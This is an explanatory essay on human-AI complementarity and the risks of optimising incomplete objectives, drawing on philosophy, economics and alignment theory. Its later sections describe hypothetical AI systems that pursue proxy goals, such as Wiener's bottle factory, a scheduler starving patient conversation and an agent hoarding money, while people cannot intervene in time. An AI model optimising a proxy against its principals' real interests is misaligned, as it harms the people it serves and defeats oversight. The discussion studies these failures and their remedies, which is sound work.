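# Human judgement with AI as a cognitive tool: the case for human-AI complementarity and the risk of optimisation without human values

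## What the claim says and where it came from

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system can make a better decision together than either could alone. Its supporters often add that an AI optimising by itself pursues whatever measure its designers gave it, without human values or wisdom. Wisdom here means the ability to handle ambiguous or novel problems, know the limits of one's knowledge and weigh other perspectives. They conclude that people should use AI as an aid to their own judgement. Complementarity is mostly a claim about accuracy, so it needs a different sort of support from the worry about optimisation, which concerns who should decide what is worth pursuing.

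### One decision, two questions

A doctor who meets a patient with advanced cancer for the first time, and has to advise for or against chemotherapy, starts by reading the patient's record. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes available to emergency doctors at a large American health system for each of 730,968 visits. The median patient had 5 notes in 2006. By 2022 the median was 359 notes, or about 58,700 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. Emergency doctors often see three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes for each patient, including reading the notes.

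The word count overstates the problem somewhat. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that roughly half the text in patient records repeats, word for word, text from elsewhere in the same record. But a reader does not know in advance which half to skip, and copying also repeats any errors.

*Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours* reports that the on-call workload in neuroradiology, the reading of brain and spine images, rose by 130% between 2009 and 2023 at one European hospital, where doctors ordered more CT scans and more complex ones. The medical literature is growing too. The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics* list 1,567,478 new citations for fiscal year 2023, around 4,300 a day, and the total now exceeds 36 million. Only a few of these papers matter for treating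 any one patient, but someone still has to find them.

All this material helps predict what will happen to the patient under each treatment. A prediction estimates a fact that someone can later check, but it does not settle what to do. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine two equally ill cancer patients, Hal and Sal, who each have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give either of them six more months but cause a good deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and has no milestone to wait for. Sal's daughter will give birth in six months, and Sal wants to be there. Their prognosis is the same, yet chemotherapy is plausibly right for Sal and wrong for Hal. The difference comes from a value judgement, a choice of what to pursue and how to trade one good against another, which no later fact settles by itself.

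Economists have put the same division into symbols. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a decision-maker picks the action *x* that maximises the expected payoff

∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s),

where θ is the unknown state of the world, *s* is a prediction, F(θ | s) gives the probabilities of the possible states in the light of that prediction, and *u* is the payoff of each action in each state. A better AI improves F. Working out *u* is a separate job, which they call judgment. Their medical example is a machine's report that a mass in the liver has about a two-in-three chance of being benign and a one-in-three chance of being malignant. On those odds, a biopsy is worth doing only if the gain from catching a cancer is more than twice the harm of a needless biopsy. The scan does not fix that ratio.

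Good predictions leave people more to decide in some cases than in others. Agrawal and colleagues also discuss a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew for certain which payments were fraudulent, the decision would be settled. In the Hal and Sal example, the prediction is assumed to be perfect, but the whole choice is still open.

The line between the two jobs is also less clean than the formula suggests. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) discusses the standard equation for estimating kidney function from a blood test. Although the equation looks like pure prediction, its makers had to choose which patients to fit it to, what to count as accurate enough, and whether to adjust for race. The choice about race meant weighing accuracy against fairness before any doctor used the equation. The adjustment made the estimate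 more accurate against the laboratory measurement, but hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for transplants, and a national task force eventually recommended an equation without it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Some decisions depend on more relevant information than a person can process.
2. An AI can process that information, but it does not supply the right ends.
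3. Combining a person with an AI remedies both lacks.
4. Therefore people should use AI to serve their own judgement, and should not leave it to optimise alone.

Whether people are overwhelmed and whether an AI reads the same chart well are separate empirical questions. The hospital figures are strong evidence that people are overwhelmed, at least in emergency medicine, but how well the AI reads the chart has to be tested separately.

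The claim about ends is harder to classify. What counts as a right end, and whether a machine could have one, are philosophical questions, but we can observe which ends a given system serves in practice. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a demonstration by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, one of Yu's co-authors. He presented the case of a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. OpenAI's model GPT-4 recommended hormone treatment when prompted to take the view of a paediatric endocrinologist. When prompted to take a health insurer's view of the same facts, it produced a scientifically grounded case for refusing the treatment.

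That supports the premise, because the model produced a competent argument for whichever party the prompt named, and so the goals came from outside the model. But the argument for keeping a person in charge doesn't settle which person that should be, or whether that person's goals are good. A human insurer and a human endocrinologist would also disagree, and so might the boy and his parents.

Agrawal and colleagues' work is sometimes useful to supporters of the claim because, in their model, only people exercise judgment. They state that this is an assumption, made because AI could not yet infer the payoffs a person attaches to outcomes. It was a reasonable simplification in 2019, but the model can't be evidence for it because the model assumes it from the start.

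The claim that human judgement and AI each make up for what the other lacks can be tested wherever someone can score the answers. It fails if people reject good AI advice or accept bad advice. The conclusion is about what people should do, which experiments alone cannot establish.

The conclusion therefore does not depend on how accurate the team is. Suppose an AI alone estimated survival better than any pairing of doctor and AI. A hospital would then have a reason to use the AI's estimates unedited, but that accuracy would not be a reason to let the AI choose between Hal's priorities and Sal's. A team can also be very accurate in pursuing a goal that was not worth pursuing. Another imaginary patient from Muralidharan and colleagues, Alice, has months to live and wants to see her granddaughter born. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life-years, a count of years weighted by how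 healthy they are, recommends palliative care and gives no reason. Although the algorithm gets better results on average than unaided doctors, Alice cannot tell whether its advice fits what she cares about.

### What "better together" means

Suppose a person working alone gets 70% of cases right, an AI working alone gets 80%, and the person with the AI gets 75%. This is augmentation, because the person does better with the AI than without it. Complementarity requires the pair to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, but here the AI alone is the most accurate.

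Real experiments produce both patterns. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who call complementarity "synergy", describe a study that ran several tasks with one interface, one pool of participants and an AI of constant accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | augmentation only |
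| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | complementarity |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Malone repeats the point in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This hypothesis is plausible, but the two tasks differ in other ways too.

Augmentation is often the comparison that matters because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, law, ethics or safety may rule out using the AI alone, however accurate it is. But vendors and researchers mislead their audience when they show augmentation and let people believe they have shown complementarity.

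Complementarity is a limited standard even when a team reaches it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that it can be computed only afterwards, from cases with known answers, so it gives a doctor no direct guidance on the current patient. It is also purely relative. A person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time achieve it by reaching 50% together, but no hospital would want a team that is wrong half the time. An average gain can hide worse results for some group of patients, and the measure doesn't count the time and effort the gain required. An AI that never erred would make complementarity impossible, since no team could improve on it.

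How well a human-AI team performs depends mostly on when the person relies on the AI, meaning follows its advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own contrary judgement was right. The standard example of a good reason to reject advice is the broken-leg case. It comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula because it omits this decisive fact. However, people also overrule formulas because of facts they wrongly believe are decisive.

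### Licklider, Engelbart and the machine as clerk

The idea of a human-AI partnership predates any AI capable of one. In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of what he did during his working hours. He reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make them comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. Worse, he found that he had chosen which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate.

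*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) divided the labour between people and machines. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Machines would do the work that can be reduced to routine: searching, calculating, plotting and testing models against data. People would also handle situations that are each very improbable but together too likely to neglect, which is close to the broken-leg case.

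Licklider promised that the partnership would outperform "man alone", which is augmentation. Whether it would also outperform a machine alone hardly mattered in 1960, because no machine could do most of the work he had in mind by itself. He also did not expect the arrangement to last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain in most of its functions one day, and defended the partnership as the best way to spend the interim, which might be 10 years or 500. He said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", so the claim that people should *always* set them needs support that he did not supply. One source of that support is the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in the same year that a machine may carry out the goal its makers stated and not the one they meant.

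In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output. He proposed increasing people's capability "to approach a complex problem situation", understand it and find solutions. He treated a person and their tools as a single system with four sorts of aid: artefacts, language, methods and training. A computer was one artefact among many, and it would achieve little unless people were trained to use it.

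His example is an architect working at a screen with a computer called the "clerk". The architect wants to be sure that no window will blind a passing driver, and the clerk calculates that one of them will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect had to care about the driver and think of asking the question.

As of December 2026, AI does more than clerical work. The strongest models often work as agents, choosing and carrying out steps themselves, whereas a tool would only inform a person who then acts. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for keeping these systems to what people intend and for monitoring them remain imperfect.

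Much of the research on people working with AI used far weaker systems than today's. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 had all appeared by June 2023. Patterson and colleagues warned in 2024 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, could read at most 128,000 tokens (word fragments), while the median chart of a patient admitted to a general ward was about 165,000 tokens long. A finding that people improve an AI's predictions may therefore no longer hold for newer systems. Findings about people, such as how readily they defer to an AI that sounds confident, are more likely to last.

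### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish whether a conclusion follows and whether facts could settle a question, but not whether a person or an AI reads a scan more accurately. Mathematics can give the exact conditions under which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, but someone has to measure whether a particular hospital ward meets those conditions.

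Head-to-head comparisons, in which people and algorithms judge the same cases separately, show which predicts better alone. Finding out what happens when the two work together takes an experiment that measures the person alone, the AI alone and the pair, and most experiments lack one of these measurements. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Only 171 of those effects included a score for the AI alone. The other 1,784 can show augmentation, where the pair beats the person alone, but cannot test complementarity, where the pair also beats the AI alone.

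Evidence from systems in daily use shows what happens under real workloads and incentives, including the damage done by a badly chosen measure. It usually lacks a comparison group, so it is hard to tell what the AI caused. Surveys and usage records show what people want from AI and how much they hand over to it, but not whether they are right to rely on it that much.

Accuracy can be scored, in a laboratory or a hospital, only against a known correct answer. This makes it possible to score a judgement about whether the mass in the liver was malignant, but not one about whether Sal should have the chemotherapy.

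## Philosophical arguments about what people and machines each lack

A person and an AI can make up for each other's failings only if they fail in different ways. The usual account is that people lack capacity and machines lack judgement. The claim about people is fairly secure, but the claim about machines is harder to assess because writers have used "judgement" for several different abilities, and a machine might have one of them without the others.

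### People settle for good enough

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon made the standard argument about what people lack. Economic theory at the time assumed a decision-maker who knows every option, works out where each one leads and picks the best. Simon objected that nobody has the memory, attention or time to do this. He called decision-making within these limits bounded rationality. In his account, a person sets a standard, looks at the options one by one and takes the first that meets it. The standard rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they aren't.

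Accepting a good enough option saves a lot of effort. Suppose someone selling a house will accept any offer in the top tenth of what buyers might pay. If the offers are independent of one another, the seller will need about ten of them on average, however many buyers there are. To be sure of getting the best price, the seller would have to hear from every buyer.

A doctor with 20 minutes and 359 notes is in a similar position. She may stop reading once she finds a diagnosis that fits, and she will be wrong if an unread note contradicts it. A machine that reads every note removes that particular limit.

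But mental shortcuts can also improve judgement. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) follow Simon in treating human thought as a way of economising on scarce resources such as working memory. They point out that a rule of thumb can do better than a full analysis because it ignores accidental patterns in past cases that won't recur. On one theory they describe, many human biases are side effects of a system that works well overall. So an AI will not always judge better than a person just because it considers more information.

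### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, built the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed when its users took it to be intelligent. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. As SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises it, deciding is computation that can be programmed, while choosing comes from judgement and includes things like emotion that can't be reduced to numbers. A program could decide which treatment would add the most months to Sal's life, but whether to have it would still be her choice.

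Weizenbaum argued that a computer learns about the world through a different kind of life from ours, so its intelligence must stay alien to some range of human affairs. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him applying this claim to whatever intelligence computers may attain "now or in the future". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took him to mean that computers will never be very clever. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* by quoting his own book, where he wrote that he sees no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence.

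In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor replied that he thought this confused ignorance with incompetence. An outsider may lack information but can decide well once informed. A foreign doctor may treat people better than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that never has an infection may still be good at treating one.

Moor also proposed a way to test this. Some decisions, such as which horse to back, have clear standards, and a record of wins and losses is enough to judge competence. Others, such as which career to pursue or what grade to give an essay, have fuzzy standards, and we judge competence largely by the reasons offered. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics and could explain which rules it had used to reach a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found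 its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

Moor has the better argument about competence, but his test has become harder to apply. MYCIN's explanations reported the rules it had used. A language model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer, as Johnson and colleagues point out in the later version of their wise-machines paper (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026). Good reasons from such a model are therefore weaker evidence of competence than MYCIN's were.

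Weizenbaum also opposed psychotherapy by computer, even if it "cured" people. He compared it with lobotomy, which "cured" some disorders, and feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. His objection is partly a value judgement about which cures are worth having and partly a prediction about patients, which researchers could test.

### Smith on reckoning and judgement

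In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning", by which he means manipulating representations without understanding what they represent. Judgement, in his sense, requires knowing that a representation can be wrong about the world, and deferring to the world when it is.

Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a long review of the book, quotes Smith's main illustration. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer obeys, a trickster swaps the stick for another, so the computer copies the file to the wrong one. A person might well have made the same mistake, but Smith argues that the computer cannot even distinguish "whatever is in the drive" from the particular stick the user meant.

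A programmer could make the computer check the stick's serial number. That would defeat this trickster, though not one who can forge serial numbers, and Smith could fairly say that the computer has only swapped one description for another. In that case, the example tells us more about what the computer understands than about how well it will perform. A patient's record might list a penicillin allergy because somebody pasted the line from another patient's notes. A doctor with judgement remembers that the record is only a description of the patient, and asks the patient about the allergy. A language model can also list entries to confirm with the patient, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the model understands the difference between the record and the patient.

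Smith also uses "judgement" for what we find missing in someone who fails to consider consequences or uphold justice, and he likens it to *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. The reviewer could not tell how much of the account was a specific mechanism and how much was a sketch still to be worked out. That complaint seems right, because keeping track of real objects and acting well are separate abilities. A skilled con artist is excellent at the first without acting well, so an argument that computers lack one ability does not show that they lack the other.

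### Chang on hard choices

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in her paper *Hard Choices* that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Typical examples are choosing between a career in law and one in graphic design, or between living in the city and living in the country.

A standard argument against calling such options equal relies on a small improvement to one of them. Let A be the law career, B the design career, and A+ the same law career with a slightly higher salary. A+ is better than A, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. Yet many people who cannot rank A and B still cannot say that A+ is better than B.

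No single scoring function can reproduce this pattern. If u(A) = u(B), then A+ scores higher than B, and if the two scores differ, one of the original careers was already better. The economists' formula for choosing the action with the highest expected payoff assumes such a function, so better predictions cannot make it work here.

The pattern could also arise because one career is better and the person doesn't know which, or because the two cannot be compared at all. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, replies that flipping a coin would be permissible in those cases but is not in a hard choice. This reply rests on an intuition, and someone who thinks a coin flip is a sensible way to end six months of indecision between two good careers will not share it.

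Chang holds that people should commit rather than drift. In an interview in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that committing to philosophy gives her a reason to be a philosopher that she did not have before. In an example from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a person can drift into a relationship with Harry, who is on a par with Tom and Dick, or can commit to Harry and so make him the best person to spend a life with. Chang holds that machines cannot commit for us. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots cannot do so either, and Goodman (2021) concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices.

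A machine can't commit for Sal because the life in question is Sal's, and a wise friend couldn't do it either for the same reason. So the argument doesn't depend on the machine lacking intelligence, and it would still hold however much the technology improved. It gives much less support to a judge or an insurer who wants to keep control of decisions about other people.

Chang argues against limiting AI to the role of an aid. She calls the attempt to do so "unfortunate", because no government could enforce the limit worldwide and because algorithms already choose the news people read and decide who gets a mortgage. She proposes designing machines that make choices but detect the hard ones and bring in a person at that point.

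### Wisdom as knowing which strategy fits

Johnson and colleagues treat machines' lack of wisdom as something engineers could measure and perhaps repair. They define wisdom by its function, which is to deal with intractable problems, those that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. A problem may be intractable because the values involved share no common scale, or because the outcome will change what the person wants, as having a child might. Sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes, or small differences at the start produce large ones later. The situation may be changing, or be unlike anything seen before. Sometimes an answer exists but computing it would take impossibly large resources. Faster computers help with this last difficulty but do little to resolve a clash of values.

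People handle such problems with two layers of strategy. Object-level strategies produce a candidate answer. They include rules of thumb, stories about what causes what, and formal procedures such as a medical risk score. These strategies conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice, but neither proverb includes a rule for when to follow the other.

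Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, manages these strategies. It finds the information a strategy needs, chooses between strategies that disagree, and checks that the result isn't absurd. Johnson and colleagues are mainly interested in *perspectival* metacognition, the part that coordinates different points of view. Their example is Daphne, a leading cardiologist with a puzzling patient:

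- She recognises that she doesn't understand the symptoms (intellectual humility).
- She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking).
- She considers whether something unusual about this patient makes the colleague's expertise less relevant (context adaptability).
- She adopts the colleague's view (epistemic deference).

They add two further skills, imagining different ways events could unfold and balancing people's competing interests.

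They think this layer is where AI is weakest. Language models can sort mathematics problems by the method each requires, and on easier problems can tell whether a step went in the right direction. But they often invent an answer when they should say they don't know, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The supporting studies mostly date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the weakness in current models is uncertain.

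Johnson and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers usually train a model by rewarding its output and not its reasoning, so it can learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning how to reach them. One remedy would be to ask the model for both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only when both are right. The second explanation is that a language model's architecture, which produces one word or word fragment at a time from the text so far, may be a poor basis for reflecting on one's own thoughts. If so, more training would not be enough. They concede that models still show some planning, for instance when rhyming a poem.

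A 2024 essay by Rudolf Laine suggests almost the opposite, that language models may have more wisdom than intelligence. The essay won a top prize in the contest reported in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. It builds on a distinction set out in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser searches for an answer when the problem arrives:

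f(x) = argmax over y of R(x, y),

where *x* is the problem, *y* a possible action and R(x, y) the expected reward of taking it. An amortised optimiser has already distilled many past cases into a rule *g*, and simply applies it, so that f(x) = g(x). A chess program that examines millions of positions is doing the first. An old player who glances at the board and dislikes the look of it is doing the second.

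Laine argues that much of wisdom is amortised, in the form of tradition, experience and a feel for what tends to work. Language models distil an enormous written record, so they should be good at this kind of wisdom. Laine is more cautious, because models seemed to understand the world less well than people do and were poor at weighing evidence. The contrast has also faded since, because newer models search far more before they answer and have solved open mathematical problems whose answers were not in the written record.

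The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. By wisdom, Laine mostly means a stock of good object-level strategies. A model can know every recorded proverb and still not know which one applies in a given situation. Laine also doesn't address whether a wise agent has good goals. Johnson and colleagues note that people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good, but they can only speculate that a wise AI would too. If the orthogonality thesis is correct, and almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, an AI could become very skilled at managing its own thinking without acquiring good goals.

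### Unwise people, failed forecasts and popular advice

In *Creating "Full-Stack" Hybrid Reasoning Systems that Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence*, Koon (2025) accepts the objection that people aren't wise either, and blames short-term human thinking for problems including climate change and political polarisation. Adding a person to an AI also adds that person's biases. Koon proposes making AI "pre-conclusive", so that it supplies information, opposing views and ways of thinking about a problem but leaves the conclusion to the person. An investment tool, for instance, could show a company's likely effect on human rights beside its financial returns.

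This is a sensible design, but Koon reports no trial of it, and a person can ignore an opposing view on a screen as easily as one in a newspaper. Still, poor human judgement alone is not a reason to hand decisions to machines, because people choose a machine's objective and produce most of its training data, so their failings can affect its decisions too. Finding out whether people or machines make more mistakes on a given task requires measuring both.

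Sceptics have also been wrong before. Moor quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote in 1972 that further significant progress in AI was "extremely unlikely". Moor agreed with him on one point, that people grasp the meaning of an ambiguous sentence at once and computers could not. His example was a pun, that Christopher Columbus had a "global recognition" no computer has ever had. Language models can now explain that pun. Each time a machine gains an ability that supposedly required judgement, there is less reason to trust the next claim that an ability requires it.

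Enthusiasts have also predicted badly. In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wrote that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in the visible future". Moor concluded that competence is an empirical question, to be settled one activity at a time, and that advice has held up better than either side's forecasts. The history is strong evidence against predictions that machines will perform badly, but it has no bearing on Chang's claim that nobody else can commit on Sal's behalf, because that claim is not a prediction about performance. Since no performance could refute it, Chang's claim also gives no grounds for expecting an AI to get things wrong.

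The most direct challenge to claims about what machines lack comes from a study of moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*. This is good evidence against the view that a machine cannot produce moral reasoning that people respect.

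The readers' ratings are weaker evidence that the advice was good. Readers were judging a text about someone else's dilemma, and none of them had to live with the result. Fluent, considerate prose may raise a rating even when the judgement behind it is poor. Developers also train models partly on human approval, so we would expect high approval whether or not the model is wise. Johnson and colleagues make the related point that an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They would also score the reasoning, using detailed new dilemmas that the model could not have met in training. All these doubts except the one about training also apply to the columnist's ratings, so the study does not show that he is the wiser adviser.

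### A permanent lack or a temporary one

Weizenbaum made both permanent and temporary claims about what computers lack. His claim that computers must remain alien to us covers all possible computers. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a more modest passage, in which he says that since we cannot *now* make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". That argument would no longer hold if someone built a wise computer. Johnson and colleagues' account is temporary in the same way, because they want to build one. Smith's position is in between. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thinks the barrier is how algorithms engage with the world, not a shortage of computing power, but he limits this claim to current and proposed forms of AI, which leaves open whether other forms could overcome the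 barrier.

If AI's deficits are temporary, the case for relying on human judgement has to be made again for each task and each new generation of systems. A hospital that kept doctors in charge in 2024 because models could not detect when their own answers were unreliable would need to check whether that was still true. Johnson and colleagues expect AI to remain a collaborative tool in the medium term, and they want it to be integrated into the world slowly because no advance test can fully establish that a machine is wise.

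If machines permanently lack something people have, someone still has to say which decisions require it. Moor thought very few do. He rejected the rule that computers should never make a decision people cannot override. If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took back the wheel, there would be a good moral case for not letting people do so. He would always forbid only letting computers decide our basic goals and values and the priorities among them. His reason was that we want computers to work for our ends, which holds however competent they become.

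That is a strong argument for people setting the goals but a weak one for having a person approve each decision. It also leaves open what happens when people and machines work together. Their different weaknesses don't automatically cancel out, because the person has to notice when the machine has gone wrong, and Simon's limits apply to that job too. For example, a doctor who needs an AI because she has no time to read a patient's whole record won't have time to check the AI's summary against it.

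## Theory of optimising an incomplete objective

Moor wanted people to set the basic goals, but people can rarely write down everything they care about when they give those goals to a machine. Designers therefore give a system a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. If the target leaves something out, a capable system can do serious harm even when it does exactly what its designers asked. Researchers have worked out some conditions under which this happens and some under which it doesn't.

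### Wiener's bottle factory

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the belief that machines must stay under human control because nothing comes out of them except what people put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy based on the games it had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen its goal but could no longer foresee its moves.

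Wiener then imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because real wars would wipe out humanity before it had enough practice. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

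In these stories, the damage happens only when people communicate their purpose incompletely and cannot step in in time. Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no signal from his limbs about their position. An off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. By contrast, an owner who counted his unsold bottles every Friday would lose at most a week's production. Where nobody can intervene in time, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire" and not a "colorful imitation of it".

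### Does intelligence bring good goals?

The orthogonality thesis is the standard reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine would stop making bottles nobody wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that intelligence can vary independently of final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. An extremely intelligent system might have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A bottle-making system with that skill could predict its owner's bankruptcy, but it would change its plans only if bankruptcy affected the number of bottles.

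Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The main philosophical objection is that there may be moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and be motivated by. David Hume would have answered that a belief can't motivate action without a desire. Bostrom accepts this support but doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent could have stronger desires that override them, or it could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts.

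Another objection comes from Derek Parfit, who argued that some preferences are irrational. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Bostrom replies that the man may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at arranging his life around this preference.

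These replies depend on a narrow definition of intelligence as skill at planning. A critic can reject that definition and hold that real intelligence includes judging which ends are worth having. But planning skill is enough to make a system dangerous, so the critic would also need to show that engineers can't build that skill without the judgement.

A more important limit is that the thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom says it does not imply that every combination of goal and intelligence is easy to build. So the thesis refutes the argument that a machine will be good because it is clever, but it does not establish how likely a real system is to have bad goals. To estimate that, we need to know what objectives people give their systems and what happens when those objectives are slightly wrong.

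### What happens to whatever the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who works through a robot. The world has L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the state of the world *s* represents limited resources. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's proxy objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the robot raises this proxy step by step as far as the resources allow.

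Suppose a hospital ward has 10 hours of nursing time to divide between treatment, *x*, and talking with patients, *y*, with *x* + *y* ≤ 10. The true utility is ln(*x*) + ln(*y*), so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the hour before. A scheduling system is set to maximise *x* alone.

| Treatment (x) | Talking (y) | Idle hours | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3.04 |
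| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |

The system first puts the four idle hours into treatment, which takes no time from anything else and raises utility from 2.20 to 3.04. After that, every extra hour of treatment replaces an hour of conversation. Increasing treatment from 7 hours to 9 adds 0.25 to utility, but cutting conversation from 3 hours to 1 subtracts 1.10, so the whole earlier gain is lost. The best division is five hours of each, which gives 3.22, but the system never reaches it. Its own score rises at every step, so a manager who sees only the treatment figures sees steady progress.

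Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on some final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Those minimums may be tolerable, so they also prove the exact conditions under which the person is certain to end up arbitrarily badly off. First, for any level of utility *u*, the set of achievable states at least as good as *u* must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

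The harm in the ward depends on diminishing returns, on competition for a shared resource, and on nothing protecting what the objective leaves out. If utility were x + y, an hour of treatment would always make up for a lost hour of conversation. Utility would reach 10 when the idle hours ran out and stay there, even with no conversation. If the logarithms stay but the hospital guarantees patients two hours of conversation, the system stops at eight hours of treatment and two of conversation. Utility is then 2.77, which is below the peak but above the 2.20 the ward started with.

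An objective can also be wrong even if it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose objective slightly rewards something that is only a means. Suppose the real goal is worth 100 points but takes more than 20 steps to reach each time, and the designers mistakenly award 5 points for every step that the agent holds money. An agent that maximises its average reward per step will hold the money forever instead of spending it on the goal.

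### Ways to repair the objective

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute its objective omits. On the ward, the robot then could not change the three hours of conversation and would stop at a utility of 3.04. But designers would have to protect a long list of things that nobody had thought to write down.

The other remedy is to let a person keep changing the objective. The person decides what to change by comparing each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility that a little more of it would add for the resources it uses. When the ward gives seven hours to treatment and three to conversation, the sensitivities are 1/7 and 1/3, so the person should tell the system to increase conversation and stop it at five hours each. Repeated corrections of this kind provably increase utility if the system wastes nothing and changes the world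 slowly compared with how often the person steps in. If the system may be wasteful, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once, which also gains nothing. Combining both remedies leads to the best achievable state, but requires the assumptions of both.

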